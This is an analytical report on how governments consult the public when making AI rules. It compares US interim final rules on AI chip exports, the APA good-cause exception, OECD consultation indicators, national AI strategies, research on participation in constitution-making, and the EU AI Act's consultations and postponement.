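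Colombia's science ministry published a draft roadmap for adopting AI only two days before it opened the consultation. It did not attach the draft to the call for comments, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders, and academics also dominated the formal consultation, so the ministry mostly heard again from the same kinds of people. The final roadmap did not identify any changes from the draft, so nobody can tell which changes industry obtained and which others did.

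Australia gave the best account of what it had heard. In its interim response in January 2024, the government linked the public's concerns to planned measures and replied to particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. In response to requests for specialist oversight, it set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards, whose work ended in September 2024.

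Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none changed its policies in response to the comments. This seems a little harsh on Australia, which had asked about a discussion paper and had no settled policy to change. Part of Australia's larger response may have come from outside the consultation. The consultation overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients.

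A larger US request followed in 2025. President Trump had ordered an AI action plan in January, and in February the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain. More than 10,000 responses arrived by mid-March. The government published them in April and released the plan in July.

OpenAI and Google had asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material. The plan partly met the first request by telling agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding certain funds. It left out copyright, on which many individuals, including artists and writers, had asked for the opposite. Some companies had wanted the government to test powerful models for national security risks. The plan included this, but a federal institute was already doing such testing.

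Like the EU's 2020 consultation, the request came before drafting but after a political decision. Trump's January order had already committed the government to American dominance in AI and to removing policies that hindered it. Respondents could influence the list of measures, but someone who wanted stricter regulation was arguing against the purpose of the plan. One of the plan's measures was to ask businesses and the public, in another request for comment, which federal regulations were hindering AI.

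## Rules issued first, with comments invited afterwards

California's privacy agency spent more than two years consulting before it adopted its rules on automated decisions. US federal agencies can sometimes avoid such a wait by issuing an interim final rule and inviting comments afterwards, when the people commenting already have to obey it. The federal government has made its main controls on exports of AI chips this way. One was a worldwide licensing scheme that a new administration abandoned two days before the comment period closed.

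### When an agency may skip prior comment

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires an agency to take comments on a proposal, and then to publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. An agency may skip both steps for "good cause". In the case of comments, this means that consulting would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Act doesn't define these words, and courts apply them unevenly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, a 2016 report for Congress. Apart from minor technical changes, courts have accepted good cause mainly in these situations:

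- Emergencies. In 2004 an appeals court let the aviation regulator bring in security grounds for suspending pilots' certificates without consulting first, because of the threat of terrorism.
- Harm from advance notice. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a court agreed that announcing price rules early could disrupt the market before they applied.
- Instructions from Congress. A statute may set procedures and a deadline that leave no room for a comment period.

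A deadline or convenience usually isn't enough by itself to justify issuing a rule before inviting comments. In 2012 a court rejected an interim rule that let makers of diesel engines pay penalties instead of meeting a pollution standard, because its purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". Agencies also need evidence for their reasons. The court once struck down an interim rule on pipeline construction because the federal energy regulator offered only its own prediction that companies would otherwise rush to build before the final rule.

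The APA also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, and an agency doesn't have to show urgency to use this exemption. Export controls have their own exemption. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, can change its rules without prior comment, as the bureau noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The same section of the Act rules out ordinary court review under the APA, so a chip company that thinks the bureau should have consulted first has little hope of winning in court on that ground.

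An interim final rule usually goes through these steps:

1. The agency writes the rule, often with input from the White House and other departments.
2. It publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons for not consulting first.
3. The rule takes effect, often on the same day, and people must comply.
4. Anyone may comment until a set date.
5. The agency may then issue a final rule that answers the comments and confirms or changes the text.

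An agency with a valid exemption can stop after step 3, and some interim rules stay in force for years without reaching step 5.

### How often agencies follow up

Between 2003 and 2010, federal agencies published 568 major rules, a category that includes rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. They issued about 35% of these rules, and about 44% of some 30,000 smaller ones, without first proposing them, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

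That 35% amounts to about 199 major rules. GAO looked at what happened next to the 123 of them in its sample. *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson 2016, *Cornell Law Review*) gives the results, and the first two rows below come from subtraction using those figures.

| What the agency did after issuing the rule | Rules | Share of the 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not ask for comments | 46 | 37% |
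| Asked for comments but issued no follow-up rule | 26 | 21% |
| Asked for comments and issued a new final rule | 51 | 41% |

When agencies followed up, they often made substantive changes, according to Government Executive's *Agencies could communicate better during rule-making, GAO says* (2013). They followed up on 51 rules, two-thirds of those on which they had asked for comments, so the share of rules they changed was at most two-thirds and probably lower. But GAO published its report only two years after the last of these rules came out, so agencies may have followed up on some of the other 26 rules later.

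Agencies that issue rules before inviting comments can leave many of those comments unanswered. The health department received 4,627 comments on a rule defining "pre-existing condition" under President Obama's health insurance law and never officially responded to any, according to The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments*.

The legal scholar Christopher Walker argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Hickman and Thomson on Post-Promulgation Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* that an agency is less likely to accept suggestions on a final text than on a rough draft. This seems right for the main policy, since officials have defended it publicly and companies have spent money complying. But a hurried text contains more mistakes, and after a few months commenters can describe how the rule affected them. The changes GAO found may therefore be mostly corrections,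 some of which the agency would have made without comments.

### Whether late comments make a rule lawful

An agency that skips comments without a valid exemption has broken the law. If it takes comments afterwards and issues a final rule, a court has to decide whether that repairs the fault. Hickman and Thomson found that courts had given very different answers:

- Late comments never cure the defect. Otherwise an agency could ignore the duty to consult first and lose nothing by it.
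- Late comments always cure it. The public did comment before the final rule, so that rule is valid whatever was wrong with the interim one.
- Late comments cure it if the agency kept an open mind. The court looks for signs that officials considered the comments seriously and were willing to change course.

Some courts instead ask whether the missing consultation caused harm. The Attorney General issued an interim rule applying a sex-offender registration law to people convicted before Congress passed it, and courts disagreed about whether the rule was lawful. In *United States v. Johnson* (2011), the court held that the government had no good cause to skip advance comment, but that the mistake hadn't harmed the defendant because the government had already considered his arguments. Courts can also send a rule back to the agency but leave it in force while the agency corrects the procedure.

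The open-mind test is hard to apply because an agency may read every comment, find the arguments weak and change nothing, or it may change a few words only to satisfy a judge. Hickman and Thomson want courts to presume that a rule is invalid if the agency took comments only after issuing it, and to make the agency prove otherwise. Courts would consider how the agency responded to comments, why it didn't invite them earlier, and whether the delay damaged democratic legitimacy.

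By contrast, the Supreme Court allowed this sequence in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In October 2017, three federal departments issued interim rules that let many more employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their staff's health insurance. The rules took effect at once and drew tens of thousands of comments, but the final versions a year later left the exemptions essentially unchanged. An appeals court had blocked the final rules, partly because it doubted that the departments had kept an open mind.

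The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that the interim rules had contained everything the APA requires in a proposal. The departments had then taken comments and explained their final decision, which was enough. The Court refused to apply an open-mind test because the APA doesn't contain one. It did not decide whether the departments had had good cause to skip comments in 2017.

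After *Little Sisters*, an agency that issues an interim rule without good cause mainly risks losing that rule in court before it can finish a final one. If the interim rule is as detailed as a proposal would have been and the agency takes comments before finalizing it, the final rule will usually survive a procedural challenge, even if the agency changes nothing in response.

The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that gives agencies nonbinding advice on procedure. Its December 2024 recommendation, *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*, encourages agencies to seek the public's views even when they properly rely on good cause and the law doesn't require them to consult. They can do so with an interim final rule, or with a direct final rule, which an agency uses when it expects no opposition and withdraws if someone objects. The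 Conference argues that public input gives officials better information and makes their decisions more legitimate.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with far easier terms for close allies than for most other countries. It also controlled exports of the trained parameters of some of the most capable AI models.

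The rule took legal effect on the day of its release and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and the comment period closed the same day. Although four months is a generous comment period, the bureau would have had no time to change the text between the last comment and the compliance date, so companies had to prepare for the rule as written.

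On 13 May, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). It promised a replacement "in the future" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The docket held 67 comments when the comment period closed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

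The announcement did not formally repeal anything. The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older requirement, for licences to send chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country, into a new section of the regulations, so exporters could easily think that the bureau had suspended that requirement too. The bureau issued guidance that it still applied only on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). By then, any company that had misread the announcement might have been breaking the law for a year.

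The bureau issued the formal repeal on 19 November 2026 as another interim final rule. It removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule in the 22 months before its repeal. The bureau described the repeal as formalising its decision of May 2025.

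### Late comments or a new president

The bureau issued the Diffusion Rule before the public could comment on it. Chip companies and allied governments protested strongly, and a proposal would have brought out their objections earlier. But the missing consultation alone may not explain the rule's failure, since the bureau has made several chip and export rules the same way and not all of them failed.

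| Interim final rule | Administration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies in any country, November 2023 | Biden | Still in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Biden, in its last week | Never enforced, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| Checks by chip factories on their customers, January 2025 | Biden, in its last week | Still in force, tightened in November 2026 |
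| Limits on exports to affiliates of blacklisted companies, September 2025 | Trump | Suspended after six weeks, until at least January 2027 |

All four were interim final rules, so the lack of prior consultation can't explain why some survived and others didn't. The change of administration can't fully explain it either. The bureau published the rule on chip factories one day after the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration kept and tightened it. The Trump administration also suspended its own September 2025 rule as part of a trade truce with China.

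A better explanation might be what each rule required and of whom. The Diffusion Rule limited sales to dozens of friendly countries, while the chip-factory rule concerned chips that might reach China illegally. The bureau wrote the chip-factory rule partly in response to public requests for clearer procedures, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Companies had therefore influenced it before it appeared, without a formal comment period. Four rules that differ in so many ways are too few to settle the matter.

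Still, the Diffusion Rule probably would not have failed without the new administration, since the officials who wrote it were unlikely to drop it within four months. Late consultation may have made the reversal a little easier, because the bureau could say it was listening to critics before companies had to comply. But the bureau didn't wait for the comment period to end, and the protests had reached it through other channels. The comments may have added detail to a decision that politics had largely settled.

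Consulting first usually gives a rule some protection against the next government. Repealing a final rule made through notice and comment normally requires another round of comments, which takes time and invites lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service notes that new administrations sometimes claim good cause to freeze their predecessors' rules, but they risk losing in court. Export rules don't have this protection, however they were made. Even if the Biden administration had consulted on the Diffusion Rule for a year, the next administration could have stopped enforcing it immediately.

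A year of consultation would also have been risky. Unless the bureau had published a proposal by early 2024, the rule would still have been a draft when the new president took office, and opponents would only have needed to delay it until then. Issuing the rule first produced a binding text, but the bargaining advantage was small because companies had little reason to offer concessions on a rule they expected the next administration to drop.

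### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, also closed a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced US chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for US companies there.

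The bureau released the text in mid-November, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. The bureau is accepting comments for 60 days, until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. Unlike with the Diffusion Rule, the bureau will have about four weeks between the end of the comment period and that deadline, when it could correct a definition or extend the deadline, although the rest of the rule already applies.

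The bureau acted out of concern that companies could use foreign data centres to get around existing controls, and that the computing power could help train AI models for weapons or cyber-espionage. A reasonable argument for not announcing such a change in advance is that Chinese companies could have signed long contracts, and data centres could have stocked up on chips, before the rule applied. The energy regulator made the same argument about pipelines. A court would probably have asked for evidence, but under the export control law the bureau doesn't have to provide any.

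The case for urgency also has some weaknesses. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power remotely was not an export, and the rule was "long-awaited", according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies therefore had plenty of warning that a rule was coming, but no text to comment on. Some of the timing may have been political. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster also points to wide concern about chips reaching China and the prospect of close scrutiny by Congress. Such pressure gives a government a reason to act quickly even if waiting a few more months would do little harm to security.

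Commenters will probably have more influence over the details than over the policy. The rule applies to data centres that provide the companies it targets with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres, and considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past arrangements open to dispute. Publishing a draft first would have let companies raise these problems before the rule put them at risk of breaking the law.

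It is also unclear who will decide what to do with the comments. They go to the bureau, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Even if the bureau's staff find a comment persuasive, they may need both to agree before changing the text.

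## Comparisons across many countries

Comparisons of dozens of countries cover many more cases than the four export rules of one US bureau, but in much less detail. Few broad AI laws exist, so the larger comparisons cover governments' general consultation habits, AI strategies and constitutions.

### The OECD's indicators

The OECD calls consultation "early-stage" when officials are still defining the problem and possible solutions, and "late-stage" once they have a preferred solution or a draft. These labels correspond fairly well to consulting before drafting and consulting on a published draft. They do not cover talks about a statute that has already passed or comments on rules already in force.

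According to the OECD, 31 countries used online consultation at the late stage in 2024, but only 17 did so always or regularly. Early online consultation barely spread, from 22 countries in 2017 to 23 in 2024. Early virtual meetings spread much more, from 13 countries to 24, probably because of the pandemic. But this increase doesn't show that early consultation has become more open, because a ministry can hold a virtual meeting with ten invited companies.

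The OECD also gives each country a score from 0 to 4 for how well it engages people when making laws. The average for statutes rose from 2.0 in 2014 to 2.26 in 2024. For subordinate regulations, which ministers can approve without parliament, it rose from 1.95 to 2.16. AI laws leave many details to subordinate regulations, on which governments consult slightly less well.

These scores measure procedure. A country earns points for having consultation systems and using them, so it could score well even if consultation never changed a draft. Governments do worst on oversight and quality control. Of 38 countries, 33 have a body that oversees consultation, but only 15 require policymakers to consider its comments after a review. Only 33% of member countries report back directly to the people they consulted, according to the OECD (2025). The scores also don't measure how long the resulting laws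 lasted, so they can't show whether early consultation makes laws more durable.

### National AI strategies

An AI strategy sets out a government's plans for AI, such as which research it will fund and sometimes what it intends to regulate. It binds nobody, but many governments wrote one before they considered legislation. *Missing Persons* (Aaronson and Zable, 2023) examined 68 countries and the EU. By October 2022, 43 of these had a strategy, 18 had tried to engage their citizens in developing it, and 13 had openly invited comments. Only Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay gave evidence that the comments had shaped the text.

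The paper's summary includes those four in the 13, but Germany consulted only organisations and isn't on the paper's list of the 13. So three of the 13 open consultations visibly changed a strategy. The evidence for Germany is also the weakest of the four, because its government summarised the comments at length but didn't explain how it had used them.

Aaronson and Zable describe when each of the 18 asked for views, which makes it possible to sort them by timing.

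| When the government asked | Countries | Gave evidence of changes |
|---|---|---|
| On a draft or discussion paper, after consulting experts | Australia, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Italy, Poland, United Kingdom, Uruguay | Chile, Germany, Uruguay |
| Before publishing the strategy, with no working document | France, Ireland, Malaysia, Norway | None |
| After publishing the strategy | India, Indonesia, Jordan, Peru | None |
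| On the existing strategy, before revising it | United States | United States |
| Before publishing, from experts and organisations only | Türkiye | None |

Only governments that showed people a text reported changes. The groups are tiny, though, and the pattern may reflect how easy changes are to see, since a government can point to what it altered only if it started from a published text.

The number of comments doesn't explain the pattern either. France received 2,407 contributions and didn't say what it had done with them, while Uruguay received 28 and an official replied to each one. Chile did the most, beginning with experts, then publishing an outline, holding workshops around the country and opening a formal consultation. It then added new objectives, including one on regulating personal data. Even so, the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, whose study Aaronson and Zable cite,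 concluded that Chile and three other Latin American governments had asked the public too late.

Aaronson and Zable relied mostly on published documents, so a government that listened but wrote nothing down counts as unresponsive. Their count also predates mass-market chatbots. Aaronson and Moreno later compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, and their findings were no more encouraging.

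### Participation in constitution-making and later democracy

Constitutions have a much longer record than AI laws, and political scientists have coded when the public took part in making them.

In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They divided constitution-making into drafting (including the choice of drafters), debating and ratifying. At each stage they recorded whether leaders kept control, the public had a real chance to shape the outcome, or the process mixed the two. They then looked at each country's later Polity score, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic states to +10 for the most democratic.

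Countries that opened all three stages later averaged +5.3, compared with −3.2 for countries whose leaders controlled all three. The next table gives the estimated effect of participation at each stage, after adjusting for earlier democracy, income, population, foreign aid and other factors. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is in brackets.

| Stage | Years 1–3 after adoption | Years 4–6 | Years 8–10 |
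|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2.24 (1.06) | 3.24 (1.07) | 2.69 (1.46) |
| Debating | 1.11 (1.42) | 0.37 (1.33) | 1.21 (1.73) |
| Ratifying | −0.31 (1.06) | 1.13 (0.98) | 1.22 (1.10) |

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that participation matters most during drafting, and that later participation is unlikely to make up for leaving people out at that stage. Democracy improved in 82% of the cases with open drafting, compared with 45% of those that consulted broadly only at the later stages.

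The data support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. Only the drafting estimates for the first two periods are significant by the usual 95% standard, but that doesn't prove that drafting matters more than the other stages. If the estimates are treated as independent, none of the six gaps between drafting and a later stage in the table is significant, and one of six is significant on the study's other democracy index.

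Only 17 constitutions had open drafting, and missing data limits the regressions in the table to between 63 and 78 constitutions. Countries already moving towards democracy may also be more willing to involve the public. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to correct for this by using major strikes before the constitution to predict how participatory the process would be. That works only if strikes affect democracy solely through constitution-making, but strikes can also help bring down a dictator.

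Other scholars doubt that participation does much. Donald Horowitz says there is "not even a scintilla of evidence" that it makes constitutions more durable or democratic, and argues that insiders in Indonesia wrote a better constitution than a more participatory process would have. Jon Elster thinks ratification matters more than public input during drafting, because few of the public's ideas reach the final text. Jennifer Widner found no correlation between public consultation and better protection of political rights.

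Eisenstadt and Maboudi, who co-wrote the 2015 study, later shifted its emphasis. Their *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019) covered 195 constitutions and found that when it considered popular participation and the inclusion of groups together, inclusion was the one that mattered. They also report that three unusually participatory processes failed: Chile's, in 2016, never produced an agreed draft, Iceland never ratified its text, and Egypt's 2012 constitution lasted no more than six months. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018), which covers constitutions adopted under democracy between 1900 and 2015, also favours inclusive agreements among political elites.

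### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average, and about 7% lasted less than two years.

The researchers expected constitutions to last longer if the public helped draft them, because people would be readier to defend such a text against an ambitious president. They had no direct measure of public participation in drafting, so they used two substitutes. The first was whether a foreign power had occupied the country around the time the constitution was drafted, which made no clear difference. The second was whether the country was becoming more democratic. Each additional point of movement towards democracy was associated with a yearly risk of replacement about 4% lower, which the paper calls only marginal support. Its conclusion that durable constitutions tend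 to come from open, participatory processes therefore goes further than its evidence on drafting.

In their follow-up book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. According to Eisenstadt and colleagues, the book covers 935 cases and concludes more firmly that participation helps constitutions survive.

In *The Citizen as Founder*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount (2008) examined 413 constitutions and found limited support for the idea that ratification improves legitimacy and endurance. Public approval at the end of the process helped in democracies but not in autocracies, where voters can rarely reject what the ruler proposes. They note an objection from theorists of deliberation that a yes-or-no vote comes too late for public discussion to change the text.

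A late vote can force changes to a draft. In Seychelles in 1992, the ruling party dominated closed drafting sessions and proposed an electoral formula that favoured the president. More than 40% of voters opposed the draft, enough to defeat it. The drafting commission then met again with the main opposition party, on live television, and took proposals from interest groups. It changed the formula, and over 70% of voters approved the new text in June 1993. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, add that drafters may anticipate a later vote and write a more acceptable text from the start. Because a vote can influence the drafting that precedes it, the effects of the two stages are hard to separate.

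In the 2007 study, ease of amendment mattered far more to how long a constitution lasted than anything about public participation. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

### Constitutions and AI statutes

Constitutions and AI statutes face different threats. In the 2007 study, a coup more than doubled the yearly risk that a country would replace its constitution. An AI statute is more likely to be undone by an election, a lobbying campaign or a technical change that makes its definitions obsolete, and an ordinary majority can usually repeal it.

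Participation also means different things in writing constitutions and writing AI rules. Eisenstadt and colleagues count the drafting of a constitution as open if voters freely elected a special body to write it, even if that body consulted nobody else. No government elects an assembly to write an AI bill. A regular parliament could still reach the top of their scale, but only by taking systematic input from civil society or working very openly. People also have more reason to care about a constitution, which applies to everyone, than about the duties of companies that build AI systems.

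Constitutions and AI rules differ less in the time they need than one might expect. Ginsburg and colleagues found that the median constitution in a sample of 148 took ten months to make, much less than the EU spent on its AI Act, so a long consultation isn't normal even for a country's highest law.

The measures of survival are harder to apply to AI rules. Elkins and colleagues count a change as an amendment if it follows the constitution's own amending procedure, and as a replacement if it doesn't, so South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution several times by amendment. By that test, Colorado's AI statute would have survived its replacement in 2026, because the legislature followed its normal procedure, even though the new law dropped the main duty of care. The test would also miss the EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk systems. A law that is easy to amend may therefore look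 durable even as legislators remove its duties.

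## Cases where consultation came first in the EU, the United Kingdom and Australia

The EU, Britain and Australia all asked the public about AI before they had drafted a law. The EU then passed its AI Act and later postponed the Act's main duties, while Britain and Australia still have no general AI law. The EU's record is long enough to trace the public's answers through to a statute. Britain and Australia matter because a study of enacted laws alone would miss them.

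### Europe's questionnaire and who answered it

In 2020, the European Commission consulted the public on a white paper, a document that sets out policy ideas before any bill exists. It received 1,215 answers to its online questionnaire, 84% of them from EU member states, and slightly more than 400 position papers. According to the memorandum attached to the later proposal, the respondents were 406 individuals, 352 companies and business associations, 160 civil society organisations and trade unions, 152 academic institutions, 73 public authorities and 72 others.

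Only 3% of those who answered the question on legislation thought existing law was fully sufficient. Respondents disagreed about whether to write a new law or amend existing ones. Support for a new law was 56% among citizens and 41% among small and medium-sized companies, but only 11% among large companies.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), by the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith, covers the 505 EU-based organisations they could identify among the respondents. They averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about how important mandatory requirements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.72 for NGOs, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.18 for businesses. Even the businesses that took part said they wanted binding rules, and the dispute was mostly about how strict the rules should be.

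The Commission consulted again in the summer of 2020, on a short paper listing its legislative options, and received 131 comments. It received about 300 more after it published its proposal in April 2021. After the Act passed, it consulted on guidelines explaining the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. The table shows who took part in the three consultations for which a breakdown exists.

| Consultation | Moment | Responses | From business | From individuals |
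|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper questionnaire, 2020 | Before drafting | 1,215 | 29% | 33% |
| Paper on legislative options, 2020 | Before drafting | 131 | 65% | 5% |
| Guidelines on banned uses, 2024 | Between enactment and effect | Nearly 400 | 47% | 6% |

Individuals made up a third of the respondents when the questions were broad and multiple-choice, and about a twentieth when the subject was narrower. Two of these consultations came before drafting, yet the share of individuals differed more between those two than between the second and the third. The format and publicity of a consultation may therefore affect who responds more than its timing does.

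### Whether the answers reached the Act

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, compared the 2020 answers with the Commission's 2021 proposal. They concluded that the proposal did not reflect the answers, and that the consultations had mainly served to validate a strategy the Commission had already chosen. They found three mismatches:

- Respondents mostly preferred separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed one law for all sectors.
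- Only 21.63% of respondents agreed with the white paper's definition of high-risk AI, but the Commission built on it anyway.
- The Commission sorted AI into four levels of risk without evidence that real harms rise in four steps.

They also found one match, the decision to concentrate the duties on high-risk systems.

The second mismatch largely disappears when the number of people who answered is considered. About 63% of the 1,215 respondents skipped the question on the definition. Of the 449 who answered it, 59% agreed, according to the European Commission. Grozdanovski and De Cooman's percentages imply that about 263 respondents agreed and 55 disagreed. Only a minority of all respondents therefore endorsed the definition, but few opposed it.

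The Commission also changed its definition of high-risk AI. In the white paper, an application was high-risk if it belonged to a risky sector and was used in a risky way. The proposal instead covered AI in safety components of regulated products, plus a list of uses under eight headings, including recruitment and border control. Businesses had called the earlier definition unclear in their position papers, and it was also a main concern for civil society groups. A list is easier to apply, so the Commission may have made the change in response to this feedback.

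Academics and civil society groups had also complained that dividing AI only into high and low risk was too simple, and the four risk levels go some way towards meeting that complaint. Grozdanovski and De Cooman are right that the Commission gave little evidence for this particular scale, but their criticism concerns the evidence on harm and doesn't show that the Commission ignored the public.

The preference for sectoral rules is harder to check. Grozdanovski and De Cooman inferred it from free-text answers and from the 131 comments on the options paper. They gave no count and had no access to the position papers. The Act is a general law, but its list of high-risk uses is partly sectoral.

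Grozdanovski and De Cooman wrote while the Act was still under negotiation, so they couldn't compare the answers with the final text. The next table makes this comparison for four of the requests.

| Request in 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirements on training data, records, information, accuracy and human oversight (at least 83% thought each important) | Included for high-risk AI | Kept |
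| A ban on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places (28% overall, 55% of citizens, 4% of business) | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Much the same, with more conditions |
| An assessment of effects on fundamental rights (a common request from civil society) | Left out | Required of public bodies and some companies |
| Self-assessment by companies instead of outside checks (a preference of business) | Allowed for most listed uses | Kept |

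The Commission included the most popular request in its proposal from the start, and a civil society demand it had left out came back during the negotiations. Citizens who wanted a full ban on biometric identification got a partial one, and businesses got self-assessment. These outcomes don't prove that the consultation influenced the rules. The white paper had already suggested most of the mandatory requirements, so respondents were approving the Commission's own idea. The Commission also ordered an outside study and held closed workshops with experts, either of which could have produced the same changes.

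Claims of success by individual respondents have the same problem. CIPL (2021), a data-policy think tank with corporate members, was pleased that the proposal incorporated several of its recommendations, including a focus on high-risk uses instead of the technology itself. But the white paper had already proposed this focus in early 2020.

In a broader test, a master's thesis at Leiden University titled *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) compared 326 of the 2020 position papers with the white paper and the final Act. Lake wrote rules that assigned sentences to themes, such as innovation, fundamental rights or oversight, and sorted the papers into six groups by the themes they stressed. Several groups mixed companies with NGOs and universities.

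The Act gave relatively more space to supervision and enforcement than the white paper did, and less to innovation. Every group's priorities matched the Act less well than they had matched the white paper. The drop was smallest for the groups that had written mainly about how to organise supervision, larger for the group that stressed rights, and largest for those that stressed innovation or industry's concerns. Lake argues that requests survive EU lawmaking if officials can turn them into enforceable duties, and that general appeals to ethics or competitiveness don't.

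This is plausible, but any statute covers enforcement in more detail than the policy paper that came before it, whatever the public asked for. Lake's method also captures the topic of a submission more than the position it took, so a company that asked for less human oversight and an NGO that asked for more could look alike. For the same reason, the poor match with industry's papers doesn't show that industry lost. A company that wanted lighter duties may have got them in an article that is still about duties. Lake treats the results as correspondence and doesn't claim that any group caused them.

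Grozdanovski and De Cooman seem right that the Commission had chosen its general approach before it consulted the public, but wrong that the answers had no effect. The answers affected the details, and US agencies also tend to give way to commenters on details. Consulting before drafting could in principle have changed the main policy as well. In the EU it didn't, probably because the political promise to legislate came before the questionnaire.

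### Chatbots and the code of practice

The 2020 questionnaire closed more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added that chapter during their negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable.

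Those rules, the most prominent part of Europe's AI law, did not come from its early consultation, and the EU did not hold a new open consultation on them before it passed the Act. Companies had other ways to be heard, and about 150 business executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules when Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. People who had just started using chatbots at work or school had no comparable opportunity, apart from writing to their representatives.

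After the EU passed the AI Act, the public could comment on how companies should comply with it. The Act leaves the details of the duties on general-purpose models to a code of practice. The Commission opened a consultation on the code on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It received almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 participants then joined the drafting process. Independent experts wrote three drafts and took comments on each. They finished the code in July 2025, two months after the deadline in the Act and about three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission also consulted for a month in spring 2025 on guidelines about which companies the duties cover.

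The EU consulted on its code of practice for general-purpose AI after the AI Act was enacted but before the Act's duties for model developers took effect. Participants commented on a published draft, and the text changed between versions, but they could not reopen the question of whether developers should have these duties. Companies could decline to sign the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The legal benefit of signing is limited, because a company that follows an official European technical standard is presumed to comply with the law, but a company that follows the code is not.

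### Postponing the high-risk duties

The Act's duties on high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies needed technical standards to comply, and member states needed authorities to supervise those companies. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, before the Act passed. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

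In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), citing the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The European Parliament and the Council changed the package considerably before adopting it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

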